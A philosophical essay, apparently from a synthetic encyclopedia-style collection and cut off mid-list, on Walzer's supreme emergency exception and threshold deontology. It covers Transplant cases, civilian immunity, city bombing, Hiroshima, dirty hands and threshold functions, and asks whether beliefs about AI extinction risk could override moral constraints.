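# Supreme emergency and threshold deontology: when catastrophe could override moral constraints, and whether beliefs about transformative AI could qualify

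## Moral constraints and the question catastrophe raises

Most people believe that some acts, such as killing an innocent person or torture, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Philosophers disagree about whether such prohibitions still hold when obeying them would allow a disaster. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may break the rules of war in a "supreme emergency", a danger both imminent and extreme in kind. Threshold deontology is the more general view that moral prohibitions hold only until the harm at stake is great enough. Other philosophers allow no exceptions. The standard examples come from war and torture, but people now raise the same question about artificial intelligence because some of the people who build and study it think it may soon destroy humanity.

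### One life against five, and against a million

A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. The choice has no other important consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, which calls this case Transplant, people universally condemn killing the healthy patient.

In a larger version of the case, the healthy patient carries a rare antibody, and a million people will die of an infection within the week unless doctors extract it, which will kill the patient. The patient is as innocent as before, and the surgeon would be doing the same kind of thing. Yet many people who were sure that the surgeon should not kill one person to save five are less sure when a million lives are at stake, and some change their answer.

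The prohibition in the first case is a constraint, which means it forbids a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, even when the act would bring about more good. Deontology is the family of moral theories that include constraints. A constraint applies to each person's own conduct. McNaughton and Rawling's *Deontology* gives an example in which I can stop you from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person myself. If the constraint is absolute, I must not do it, even though two people will then be killed instead of one. Critics object that if killings are bad, fewer of them must be better. Philosophers call this problem the paradox of deontology and have not agreed on a solution.

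Constraints do not cover every act that leads to a death. Most people think that someone may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a side track where it will kill one. The numbers match those in Transplant, so something else must explain the difference. One explanation is that the surgeon needs the healthy patient's body to save the five, whereas the five workers would be just as safe if the side track were empty. Another is that the surgeon intends to kill as a means of saving the others, while the person at the switch only foresees a death. Both explanations have critics, but the rules of war also distinguish between intended and foreseen deaths.

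Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results, so no kind of act is ruled out in itself. A consequentialist who accepts Transplant as described must conclude that the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient. Many consequentialists add that real cases are never this simple, since people would avoid a hospital that killed patients for their organs. Rule consequentialists assess rules instead of single acts. They favour a simple ban on killing the innocent, because people would follow a more complicated rule badly and would lose a valuable reluctance to kill. But McNaughton and Rawling point out that even this ban has an exception for catastrophe.

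Absolutism is the view that nobody may ever break certain constraints, whatever the consequences, so an absolutist gives the same answer about the million as about the five. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally taken this position on the intentional killing of innocent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates absolutism with a saying that Immanuel Kant endorsed, that justice should be done though the world perish.

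Threshold deontologists, also known as moderate deontologists, agree with absolutists that a constraint should not be broken to save five people, but agree with consequentialists that it may be broken to save a million. They think that constraints hold until the harm to be averted is great enough, and they usually set that threshold very high, so their verdicts in ordinary life are much like an absolutist's. An obvious objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Threshold deontologists also have to decide whether breaking the constraint beyond the threshold is merely permitted or required.

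The three views fit on a single scale. Rawling, in a later book with the same title, *Deontology*, describes a constraint as a reason with a certain strength. Let *g* be the good a killing would do after subtracting the victim's death, and let *w* be the strength of the extra reason the constraint supplies against it. The killing is wrong whenever *w* is greater than *g*. The consequentialist sets *w* at zero, the absolutist sets it at infinity, and the threshold deontologist sets it at a finite value above zero. If *w* is worth a thousand lives, the surgeon must not kill one person to save five, a net gain of four, but may kill one to save a million.

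This picture is convenient, but some deontologists would reject it. They doubt that a person's reason not to kill can be put on the same scale as the value of an outcome without losing what made it a constraint. Still, the picture shows that if *w* is finite, however large, some harm is big enough to outweigh it, which matters a good deal for catastrophes.

### Just war theory and the protection of civilians

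War is a practical counterpart to these abstract cases. Just war theory is the attempt to justify at least some wars while limiting them. Its defenders take a position between pacifists, who think no war is justified in practice, and so-called realists, who think morality doesn't apply once the fighting starts. The theory has two traditional parts, which have Latin names.

The first part, *jus ad bellum*, concerns the right to go to war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six usual conditions: a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention, a reasonable prospect of success, proportionality (the good achieved must outweigh the harm done) and last resort. The second part, *jus in bello*, concerns right conduct during a war. It requires fighters to distinguish civilians from military targets and attack only the latter, to keep any harm they foresee but do not intend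 proportionate to the military advantage, and to use the least harmful means available.

Noncombatant immunity, the rule against deliberately attacking civilians in war, belongs to the second part, so on the traditional view it binds both sides, whatever they are fighting for. Even a country justly defending itself against an unprovoked invasion has no right to aim its bombs at the invader's schools. The rule is a constraint in the sense used above because it holds even if killing civilians would shorten the war and save lives overall.

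The rule permits some harm to civilians. An air force may bomb a munitions factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, provided that their deaths are not excessive relative to what the raid achieves. But it may not bomb the same people to frighten their government into surrender. Even if both raids kill the same number of people, the attackers in the second intend the deaths and need them for the plan to work, just as the surgeon needs the healthy patient's organs.

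Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) is the best-known modern defence of this traditional position. In the same year, governments wrote the protection of civilians into the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Revisionist philosophers have since questioned much of the traditional view, including the moral basis of civilian immunity, though most of them would leave the law roughly as it is. Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies is more striking because he is the leading defender of civilian immunity.

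### Five questions for any exception

The case of the million is simple because the surgeon knows everything that matters. The infection will certainly kill a million people within the week, the antibody will stop it and nothing else will, and there is nobody else to consult. Real decision-makers seldom have even one of these assurances, so anyone who thinks catastrophe can lift a constraint has to say how much of the surgeon's certainty can be missing, which raises five questions.

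1. How bad must the harm be? Threshold deontologists tend to answer with a number of lives. Walzer looks to the kind of harm, and would distinguish the massacre of a people from an ordinary military defeat.

2. How probable must it be? Writers on war often work with expected harm, in which each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability, including the outcome in which the threat never materialises. By that method a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a smaller harm that is certain. Whether such a chance can also override a constraint is a further matter.

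3. How close must it be? The harm itself may be near, or the last chance of preventing it may be. An asteroid due to strike in thirty years is a distant harm, but if the only possible launch date for a mission to deflect it falls this month, the decision is urgent.

4. Would the forbidden act work, and is it the only one that would? If the antibody turns out to be useless, the surgeon has killed a patient and the million die anyway. If a blood sample would have been enough, the killing was needless.

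5. Who decides? A principle that lets the surgeon kill in a real emergency will also be available to a surgeon who is mistaken about the infection, or who is lying about it. Governments, courts and private individuals differ in what they know, in who can check them and in what authority they have to act for others.

Most of these questions have counterparts among the conditions for going to war. Proportionality bears on how bad and how probable the harm is, prospects of success and last resort on the fourth question, and legitimate authority on the fifth. A state that meets all six conditions may go to war, but it still has to spare civilians. Someone who claims an exception to noncombatant immunity therefore has to justify breaking a rule that applies even when the war is just.

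It is also unclear how the answers combine. One could forbid any act that fails on even one question, or let a strong answer make up for a weak one, for instance by accepting a lower probability when the harm is worse. A similar disagreement exists about war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is a mistake to treat the traditional conditions as a checklist, because a war with little chance of success might still be a state's least awful option. On that account, only proportionality and necessity are strictly required. How the answers combine matters little when a danger is grave, certain and near, but it matters a great deal for AI, where the feared harm is the worst imaginable and everything else about it is in dispute.

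### Transformative AI and existential catastrophe

Transformative AI is roughly defined as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. The term comes from work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016) gave this definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and, because it left so much to judgement, added a more detailed one with three alternatives. AI would count if it could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drove such a transition. It would also count if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of its wages. The third alternative covers technologies such as surveillance or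 autonomous weapons, if they became the main cause of a change on that scale.

Other writers use the term more loosely, for example to mean AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares several such definitions and notes that even the comparison with the industrial revolution is hard to make precise. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that the term refers to a very large change, possibly well beyond what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution". None of these definitions mentions disaster, so AI could be transformative and turn out well.

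An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The latter includes outcomes people would survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Nick Bostrom introduced the related term "existential risk" in 2002, and Toby Ord later defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the rival definitions, which differ over whether to judge by how things turn out or by what could be expected beforehand, and over whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. The scale of the catastrophe matters more to the ethics of emergency than these distinctions. Walzer had in mind the destruction of a political community, whereas extinction would kill more than eight billion people and prevent any later generation from existing.

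Some people expect both transformative AI and an existential catastrophe soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade above 10%, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Extinction would exceed any threshold set in thousands or millions of lives, so people with such beliefs face the question of whether ordinary moral rules still bind them. Critics often accuse them of inconsistency, arguing that anyone who really believed this would at least be discussing drastic action. The question is now a practical one. On April 10, 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and a Texas man stands accused of the attack, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*.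 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a worldwide ban on superhuman AI, argued against such violence in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), partly on the grounds that it does not work. One commenter on the essay said that people had responded by asking whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. AI developers face a version of the same question. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the well-being they produce, might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

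## Walzer's argument for a supreme emergency exception

Walzer rejects some less demanding exceptions to the rules of war before making his own in chapter 16 of *Just and Unjust Wars*.

Walzer describes four things a country fighting a just war can do when the rules stand in the way of victory. It can ignore them, as Mao Zedong recommended when he mocked an ancient Chinese duke who lost a battle because he refused to attack an army while it was crossing a river. It can relax them by degrees, allowing itself more the better its cause is. It can obey them whatever happens. Or it can obey them until a catastrophe is imminent and only then break them. Walzer defends this fourth option, adapting the old saying to mean that we should do justice unless the heavens really are about to fall.

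Walzer objects to relaxing the rules by degrees, which he calls the "sliding scale," for two reasons. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, so the scale would let most armies do terrible things with a clear conscience. It also implies that civilians on the wrong side have weaker rights than other people. Walzer thinks their rights remain at full strength even when a leader overrides them, which is why he wants leaders to hold out for so long before doing so and thinks they are guilty afterwards.

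### Churchill's phrase and the two criteria

Winston Churchill coined the phrase "supreme emergency" to describe Britain's situation in 1939, when he was the minister in charge of the navy. He wanted to lay mines in the waters of neutral Norway to stop ships carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. This would violate Norway's rights and probably bring the war to its people. Walzer thinks there was no emergency at the time, and that Churchill broke the rules "at the first minute rather than the last". The Allied armies had not yet fought a battle, and the British trusted their navy and were hoping for a quick victory, not trying to escape defeat. The navy laid the mines on April 8, 1940, Germany invaded Norway the next day, and the ore kept reaching Germany for the rest of the war.

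Walzer nevertheless finds an argument in the phrase. He suggests that there may be a danger beyond the ordinary dangers of war that justifies measures the rules forbid. Such a danger must be both imminent and of an extreme kind, so one that is "close but not serious" or "serious but not close" is not a supreme emergency. Imminence here means the closeness of the harm itself, which in his main example is the enemy's victory. An army that will seize a border province next week fails the second criterion, and a movement that wants to exterminate its neighbours but has no weapons fails the first.

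People at war seldom agree about how serious a danger is, so they tend to treat its closeness alone as a justification for extreme measures. Walzer's example is a remark by the British politician Stanley Baldwin, who in 1932 doubted that any treaty could prevent the bombing of cities. Baldwin said that a man with his back to the wall who is about to be killed will use whatever weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer thinks this argument fails for both individuals and countries. Individuals do not always attack innocent people to save themselves, and others often tell them they have a duty to accept the risk of death. And a country facing defeat is seldom like a man facing death. It may lose some territory or have to pay a large indemnity, or its defeat may lead to the murder of millions. Leaders say their backs are to the wall in all these cases, so the phrase does not help identify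 which of them would justify killing civilians.

Walzer's standard for the second criterion is a historical example, Nazism. He writes that it was "an ultimate threat to everything decent in our lives" and that the consequences of its victory were beyond calculation. He does not argue for this at length, because he thinks the record of Nazi rule is enough. He also warns that governments describe nearly every enemy this way, and that a detached observer would only sometimes believe them. Almost everyone agrees about the example, but it leaves open how far a danger can fall short of Nazism and still qualify.

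### The wager

Walzer thinks that Britain met both criteria from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. During that time, its government turned from bombing military targets to bombing cities. In June 1940 it still forbade indiscriminate bombing. In November, after a German raid on Coventry, it told crews to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 it was directing them to residential areas instead of dockyards and aircraft factories. By Walzer's figures, the campaign killed some 300,000 Germans over the whole war, most of them civilians. Historians dispute what it achieved, but Walzer's argument starts from the situation Britain's leaders faced at the time. Their bombers could rarely hit anything smaller than a city, and they had no other means of attacking Germany.

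Walzer imagines himself in their place, believing that unless he bombs the cities, the chance of ever defeating Germany will fall sharply. He must decide whether to "wager" a determinate crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi triumph. The crime is certain, while the evil is only likely and the bombing may fail to prevent it. He declines to put figures on any of this, but holds that the more certain a German victory seemed without the bombing, the more justified the bombing was.

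The person who makes the wager must study the case as closely as they can, take the best advice they can find and look for alternatives. If there is another way of averting the evil, or even a reasonable chance of one, they must take it. Their perception of the danger must be neither hysterical nor self-serving. Walzer says that someone who meets these conditions is obliged to go ahead, not merely permitted to.

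All of these conditions except the one about alternatives concern how a person decides, so someone can satisfy them and still be wrong. Walzer accepts this. He points out that even if Britain bombs the cities and wins the war, the crime may have been unnecessary, because nobody can run the war again without it to find out. The conditions offer some protection against carelessness and bad faith but little against honest error. The one about hysteria is also hard to apply to oneself, since frightened people generally think their fear is reasonable.

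Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, rejects the wager. In his view, Walzer gives full weight to the enormity of the threat but too little to the enormity of the means. He argues that anyone who proposes to kill civilians on a large scale needs very strong reasons to believe that the killing will avert the disaster and that nothing else will, and must otherwise refrain, however desperate they are. When nobody knows what will work, Walzer therefore places the risk on the enemy's civilians, who may die for nothing, while Primoratz places it on the threatened people, who may perish because no remedy looked reliable enough. Primoratz's rule is harder to abuse, but few governments in a real crisis could satisfy it, and he accepts that it makes killing civilians "almost absolutely wrong".

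Walzer also argues that the victims being German did not make the bombing easier to justify. He asks what people would have thought if victory had required the deliberate slaughter of civilians in occupied French cities. He says nearly everyone would have found that harder to defend, although French and German civilians had the same right not to be murdered. Anyone who accepts the argument for Germany therefore has to accept it for France.

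By July 1942 Churchill himself said that Soviet resistance and America's entry into the war had opened other ways of winning. Britain kept bombing cities until the spring of 1945 and destroyed Dresden that February, when the war was almost over. The bombing killed most of its civilian victims after the emergency had passed, so under Walzer's argument, most of the campaign he uses to illustrate it was wrong.

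### Why Hiroshima fails the test

In the later years of the war, Arthur Harris, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, argued that destroying cities would end the fighting sooner and save lives overall. Walzer thinks no such argument can justify the exception, even if its predictions are correct. Once a country is no longer in danger of a disastrous defeat, it is choosing between a faster and a slower victory, or between smaller and larger losses, and the rules of war apply to exactly such choices.

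The atomic bombing of Hiroshima is the hardest case for this limit, because victory without the bomb seemed likely to take so many lives. Japan had lost the war by the summer of 1945 but would not surrender unconditionally, and it had more than two million soldiers ready to resist an invasion. The battle for Okinawa had just caused almost 80,000 American casualties and killed most of the Japanese garrison of 120,000. President Truman's military advisers feared up to a million more American casualties, and Japan's losses would have been far higher. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said nobody in his position could have failed to use a weapon that might save so many lives. Walzer concedes that a slaughter of millions is a great evil, and that an imminent one might warrant extreme measures.

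Walzer replies that the Americans were averting a slaughter they had threatened themselves. Britain's argument in 1940 was that if it did not bomb cities, the Nazis would win and murder their opponents, whereas the American argument was that if the United States did not drop the bomb, it would do something worse. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, defended the bomb by saying that it had killed fewer people than further incendiary raids would have. But those would have been American raids, and an earlier one had already killed an estimated 100,000 people in Tokyo. The invasion was also an American choice, necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks the United States should have tried to negotiate before killing anyone to get that surrender.

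The reply depends partly on Walzer's view of Japan, whose rulers he describes as engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" than Germany's. The philosopher Stephen Nathanson, whose criticisms Primoratz discusses, objects that Japanese atrocities were also systematic and huge in scale. Japanese armies were still fighting in China, so the Americans were not the only people who would have gone on killing. If Nathanson is right, the United States had a better reason to insist on overthrowing Japan's government than Walzer allows, but it was still in no danger of losing the war. The case also brings out a condition that Walzer does not list with his two criteria: people cannot plead an emergency they could end by changing their own policy.

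### Dirty hands

Walzer holds that a leader who is right to make the wager has still committed murder. He had developed the idea behind this verdict four years before the book, in *Political Action* (Walzer, 1973). He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. One of Walzer's examples is a decent candidate who can win an important election only by promising a dishonest local party boss control over school construction contracts. Another is a newly elected leader who has promised to end a colonial war. Although he believes that torture is always wrong, he orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where his side has planted bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day.

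Walzer thinks the leader does the right thing but is also guilty of a moral crime. The leader must believe he is guilty and be willing to bear the guilt, because he has no other way to show that he is both a good man and fit for politics. Walzer writes that "it is by his dirty hands that we know him". It is not enough for the leader to feel sad, like the soldier in St Augustine who regrets having to kill in a just war but does not think it wrong.

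Both examples fall far short of a supreme emergency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that the torture would save perhaps hundreds of people, while Walzer's later writings require a threat of devastation to whole peoples or their ways of life. Walzer's account of dirty hands therefore explains what a leader is guilty of after breaking a constraint, but it does not specify how much must be at stake before breaking one is right, so someone could accept the account and set the threshold anywhere.

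Several philosophers doubt that the idea adds anything. For Primoratz, a supreme emergency is a conflict between two duties, one of which is weightier. A leader who follows the weightier duty does what he ought to do, all things considered, and should regret violating the other. Coleman (2015) argues in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* that the principles for violating some people's rights to protect others are already well understood, and that an emergency doesn't make anyone's hands dirtier than war already does.

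Much of this dispute is about whether to call the leader's state guilt or regret, but the choice has practical consequences. After the war, Britain did not give Harris the peerage that other well-known commanders received. When Walzer wrote, Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the fighter pilots who had died but none for the bomber crews, whose losses were much heavier. Walzer sees this denial of honours as a clumsy and rather cruel way of reaffirming a rule that the country had broken. He would have preferred Churchill to tell the public about the wrong done to secure their survival. If leaders need only feel regret, it is hard to see why a country should reaffirm the rule in either way. But guilt is a poor safeguard against mistakes, because a leader can sincerely feel guilty about killings that were unnecessary.

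### A threat to a single community

Walzer next supposes that Nazi Germany had threatened only Britain, rather than most of Europe, and asks whether a government may kill innocent people to save its own community alone. He is "inclined" to say yes, "though not without hesitation and worry". He says leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law but cannot sacrifice their fellow citizens.

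This reason is weaker than it looks, because a duty to protect some people does not by itself give anyone permission to kill others. Parents should not sacrifice their children to a principle either, yet most people would say that a parent may not kill someone else's child to save their own. Walzer agrees that an individual whose life is in danger may attack only the attacker. He admits that he may be unable to explain why communities have a larger right without treating communal life as something transcendent, which he does not believe it is.

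Walzer holds that a nation in a supreme emergency may kill innocent people to save itself, though an individual may not. He suggests that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but that a world where entire peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. He calls the survival and freedom of political communities the highest values of international society. He rejects the explanation that a nation contains more lives than a person, because it would give a large nation a greater right to kill innocent people than a small one, and he very much doubts that large nations have such a right.

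Walzer's threshold therefore differs from one that counts lives. A people of 300,000 facing extermination could meet it even though a great power that expected to lose a million soldiers in a war it was sure to win could not. Numbers still matter once an emergency exists because the remaining restraints are usefulness and proportionality, which is why Walzer calls his view "the utilitarianism of extremity". The chapter leaves open whether a small people could justifiably kill more civilians than it has members.

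Walzer (1988) says more about the value of communities in *Emergency ethics*, a lecture at the US Air Force Academy. He borrows Edmund Burke's picture of a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. Its members have inherited a way of life and expect to hand it on. A country can lose territory, prestige or its form of government without losing this continuity, which he calls its "ongoingness". When that continuity is in danger, people face a loss greater than any they can imagine "except for the destruction of humanity itself". He adds that a community can be replaced only by eliminating its members or forcing them to live differently.

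The lecture explains why the end of a people is worse than the sum of its members' deaths by locating the community's value in what its members care about, without appealing to anything transcendent. It doesn't explain why caring about their community entitles members to kill outsiders who have communities of their own. It also makes the danger harder to define, because a conqueror who bans a people's language and religion forces them to live differently without killing anyone. It is doubtful that this would justify bombing the conqueror's cities.

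### What has to be at stake

John Rawls, who had served as an infantryman in the Pacific, accepted the exception and believed he was following Walzer. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) allowed that Britain could bomb cities while it faced Germany alone, but denied that the exception covered Hiroshima or the firebombing of Tokyo. He held that the exception depends on whether certain objective circumstances are present, which implies that a government's sincere belief that it faces an emergency is not enough.

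Rawls's reasons differ from Walzer's, however. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he says that Germany could not be allowed to win because Nazism threatened incalculable evil for civilised life everywhere and the future of constitutional democracy in Europe was at stake. He does not give Britain's survival as a separate reason. He invokes the exception on behalf of all "well-ordered" societies, roughly those that are peaceful and respect human rights. It seems to follow that a single people facing extermination could not invoke the exception if civilisation elsewhere was safe.

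That would avoid the problem of partiality in Walzer's version, since people everywhere have an interest in the survival of decent societies. But it would be hard to justify denying the exception to a people about to be massacred on the grounds that nobody else shares their danger. Even this narrower exception may conflict with Rawls's own theory of justice. Medina argues in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that the theory requires people to treat one another as ends, while the exception allows a government to treat innocent civilians merely as means.

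Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether the stakes are the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation, and whether the idea is neutral, so that an enemy could use it too. If the exception depends on the survival of a community, it is difficult to exclude the enemy. Suppose that a country starts an unjust war and begins to lose, and that its opponents then set out to exterminate its population. Its people now face the loss that Walzer describes. Walzer introduced the exception to settle a conflict between a just cause and the rules of fighting, but the aggressor now has a just cause as well, because it is defending its people against extermination.

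Waldron reads Walzer as thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the conditions that make ordinary restraint workable no longer hold. He does not think Walzer is proposing a change to the laws of war. This fits Walzer's remark that the rules of war make no provision for extreme cases. On this reading, no military manual should contain a supreme emergency clause, and a government that acted on Walzer's argument would be acting outside the law, though it would still have to know which dangers qualify.

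Primoratz gives the most precise answer, finding four different stakes in Walzer's writings: morality itself, an age of barbarism across much of Europe, the extermination or enslavement of one nation, and the survival and freedom of a political community. He cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because people go on thinking and acting morally even in the worst conditions, including the Nazi and Soviet camps. He also finds "survival and freedom" ambiguous, since it could mean the lives and liberty of a people or the independence of a state. He argues that the world would be better without some states, and that even a good state's loss of independence does not justify the mass killing of civilians.

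Primoratz therefore distinguishes the defeat of a state from a "moral disaster", a term he reserves for the extermination of a people and for ethnic cleansing, the violent removal of a people from its land. Walzer does not discuss ethnic cleansing, but Primoratz includes it because a people without a homeland can hardly maintain its institutions and way of life. He leaves out enslavement, partly because the term is too broad and partly because enslaved people can hope to become free, whereas extermination is irreversible. Like Walzer, he holds that an extreme enough harm can override civilian immunity, and he borrows the idea of ongoingness to explain why the murder of a people differs from the murder of an individual.

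This improves on "survival and freedom", because a government about to lose a war can no longer treat its own fall as the end of its people. But the exact boundary is less secure. If enslavement is excluded because it might be reversed, that should count against including ethnic cleansing too, since some expelled peoples do return. The Soviet Union deported the Chechens in 1944 and let them go home from 1957. The narrower definition also does not settle Walzer's main example. Britain did not face extermination in 1940, but other peoples in Europe did, and Primoratz accepts that a threat to several peoples is an even stronger reason than a threat to one. Yet he considers the bombing of German cities an atrocity with no justification. If the danger to those other peoples counts, that verdict must rest mostly on his demand for very strong evidence that the killing will work.

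Critics have accused Walzer of contradicting his own attacks on utilitarianism, on realism and on terrorism by non-state groups. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, finds the exception morally troubling but defends it as "tightly cabined" and consistent with Walzer's pluralism about the foundations of morality, the high value he places on political communities, and his doubt that abstract philosophy can answer urgent political questions. This is a good answer to the charge of contradiction, because a pluralist can let consequences prevail in extreme cases without becoming a utilitarian. It is a weaker answer to Primoratz's complaint, because the limits of an exception for threats to a community's "survival and freedom" depend on how those words are interpreted. And if abstract philosophy cannot be used to determine in advance which threats qualify, leaders must decide whether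 their own emergency does.

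## Threshold deontology and where the threshold lies

Walzer identifies supreme emergencies by example. Threshold deontology, a related but more general view, states the condition abstractly. It holds that certain kinds of act, such as killing or torturing an innocent person, are wrong unless they avert a harm greater than a threshold, T. Above T, the consequences determine what to do. T may be the same for every kind of act, or it may rise with the gravity of the act.

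### Origins of the view

In *War and Massacre* (1972), Thomas Nagel suggested that nobody may deliberately kill an innocent person unless it is the only way to prevent a very great evil, such as fifty innocent deaths. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats individual rights as strict limits on what anyone may do. In a footnote, Nozick asked whether people may violate these limits to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said that he hoped largely to avoid the question. He later explained that he had not imagined a smooth transition, and compared the change to catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden change.

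Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, gave the view its name. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000) reports that Moore declared himself a "threshold deontologist" in a 1989 article on torture. In his version, a constraint gives way especially when breaking it averts something horrible, rather than merely making people well off. He compares the threshold to the top of a dam, an image he credits to Joseph Raz. Water can keep rising behind the dam without getting past it, but spills over once it reaches the top.

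Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished infringing a right from violating it in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Anyone who acts against a right infringes it, but they violate it only if they had no justification. Absolutists think every infringement of a constraint is also a violation, while threshold deontologists think some infringements are permissible.

The main argument for the view rests on a pair of cases like those in Johnson's *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)* (2019). In one, a series of nuclear devices is about to kill everyone from Washington to Boston. Janik can stop them only by removing a detonator that someone has placed inside an innocent bystander, which will kill the bystander. In the other, a surgeon called Leona faces the choice in Transplant. Absolutism forbids both killings, even though Janik's would save millions. Many people think that Leona must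 not kill her patient but find it incredible that Janik must let millions die, and a threshold is the simplest way to hold both beliefs. The argument gives them a reason to think that there is a threshold, but it does not explain why there should be one, and most of the objections start from that gap.

### Fixed thresholds, ratios and functions

A single threshold for every constraint is hard to defend. If T were always a thousand lives, it would be wrong to lie to save nine hundred people. The philosopher Samantha Brennan observes that much less must be at stake to justify punching someone on the nose than to justify killing them. Most threshold deontologists therefore let T rise with the seriousness of the act, an approach the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a sliding scale.

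The gravity of an act also depends on how many people it wrongs. Suppose T for killing is fixed at a net gain of a thousand lives. Someone may then kill one person to save 1,001, or ten million to save 10,001,000. The constraint has almost disappeared in the larger case, because it gives ten million victims no more protection in total than it gives one.

A ratio avoids this by requiring a certain number of lives saved for each person killed. Cook (2017), in *Deontologists Can Be Moderate*, reads Nagel's figure as a ratio of about 50 to 1, so that killing ten people would require saving five hundred. But a constant ratio can be too strict when the numbers are very large. Wonnell (2011), in *Deontology, Thresholds, and Efficiency*, supposes that we may kill ten innocent people only if doing so saves ten thousand, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The same ratio would rule out using an atomic bomb that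 killed ten million innocent people and saved the human race of seven billion, since that is only 700 to 1, and Wonnell thinks this may be the wrong answer.

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality* (2010), propose a more flexible method. To add moral constraints to economic analysis while keeping its precision, they use mathematical threshold functions to determine whether an act or a legal rule may infringe a constraint. A function can combine a fixed amount with an amount for each victim and give different weights to different kinds of harm. Suppose that a killing must save at least 9,000 lives plus another 100 for each victim. This rule matches Wonnell's requirement that killing ten people must save 10,000, but it permits the atomic bomb.

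| Rule for killing innocent people | Lives it must save if there is 1 victim | 10 victims | 10 million victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: a net gain of 1,000 lives | 1,001 | 1,010 | 10,001,000 |
| Ratio: 1,000 lives per victim | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| Function: 9,000 lives plus 100 per victim | 9,100 | 10,000 | about 1 billion |

The only basis for the numbers in the last row is that they fit the two judgements. With enough terms, a function can fit almost any set of judgements, so a good fit is not much evidence that the function describes anything real. Wonnell suspects that the two cases raise separate moral questions and that no linear rule covers both. He also warns that the method is open to political abuse, because officials have so much freedom to decide which acts a constraint covers and when it can be overridden.

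A threshold also needs a rule about what counts towards it. It seems wrong to murder someone to prevent any number of minor headaches, although enough headaches would add up to a great deal of pain. Brennan therefore proposes two restrictions, which Cook discusses in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (2017). Each person who benefits must have at least some minimum at stake, and at least one of them must have as much at stake as the victim. Cook objects that the second restriction has strange results. If a million people will lose their thumbs unless I remove one person's arm, the thumbs count for nothing, because losing an arm is worse than losing a thumb. But if one more person is in danger of losing an arm, all million thumbs can count. Without some such restriction, however, preventing enough trivial harms could justify a killing. The problem is less pressing for catastrophes,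 where the people in danger stand to lose as much as the victim.

Finally, it is unclear how to reason once the harm exceeds T. Suppose that killing one person would save a thousand, enough to exceed T, and that killing a second would save two more. If consequences alone then settle what to do, the second killing is also right, although saving two people would not justify a killing on its own. A required ratio of lives saved to people killed, applied to each additional victim, would forbid it. The dam metaphor is misleading here because it suggests that the constraint stops mattering once the water spills over.

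### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

Alexander's basic complaint is that threshold deontologists cannot explain why the threshold T is one number and not another. If the threshold for torture is a thousand lives, they should be able to say why it is not nine hundred or two thousand. In a later essay, he says that even if almost everyone's intuitions supported a threshold of 56, he would still want a deeper explanation of why those intuitions should settle the matter.

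Moore's early reply was that a vague boundary can still be real. Nobody can say exactly how many stones make a heap, but heaps exist, and a single stone is not one. Similarly, we may be sure that torture is wrong when it would save two people and right when it would save a city, even if we don't know where in between it becomes right. This is a good answer to anyone who demands an exact number.

It is a weaker answer to Ellis (1992), in *Deontology, Incommensurability and the Arbitrary*. Ellis imagines terrorists who have hijacked an aeroplane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless I murder someone. He calls murdering one person to save one "Act 1", murdering one to save two "Act 2", and so on up to "Act 400". Threshold deontologists think that Act 1 is wrong and, he supposes, that Act 400 is right. They therefore seem committed to four claims that cannot all be true:

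1. At some number, the act stops being wrong and becomes right.
2. Any choice of that number is arbitrary.
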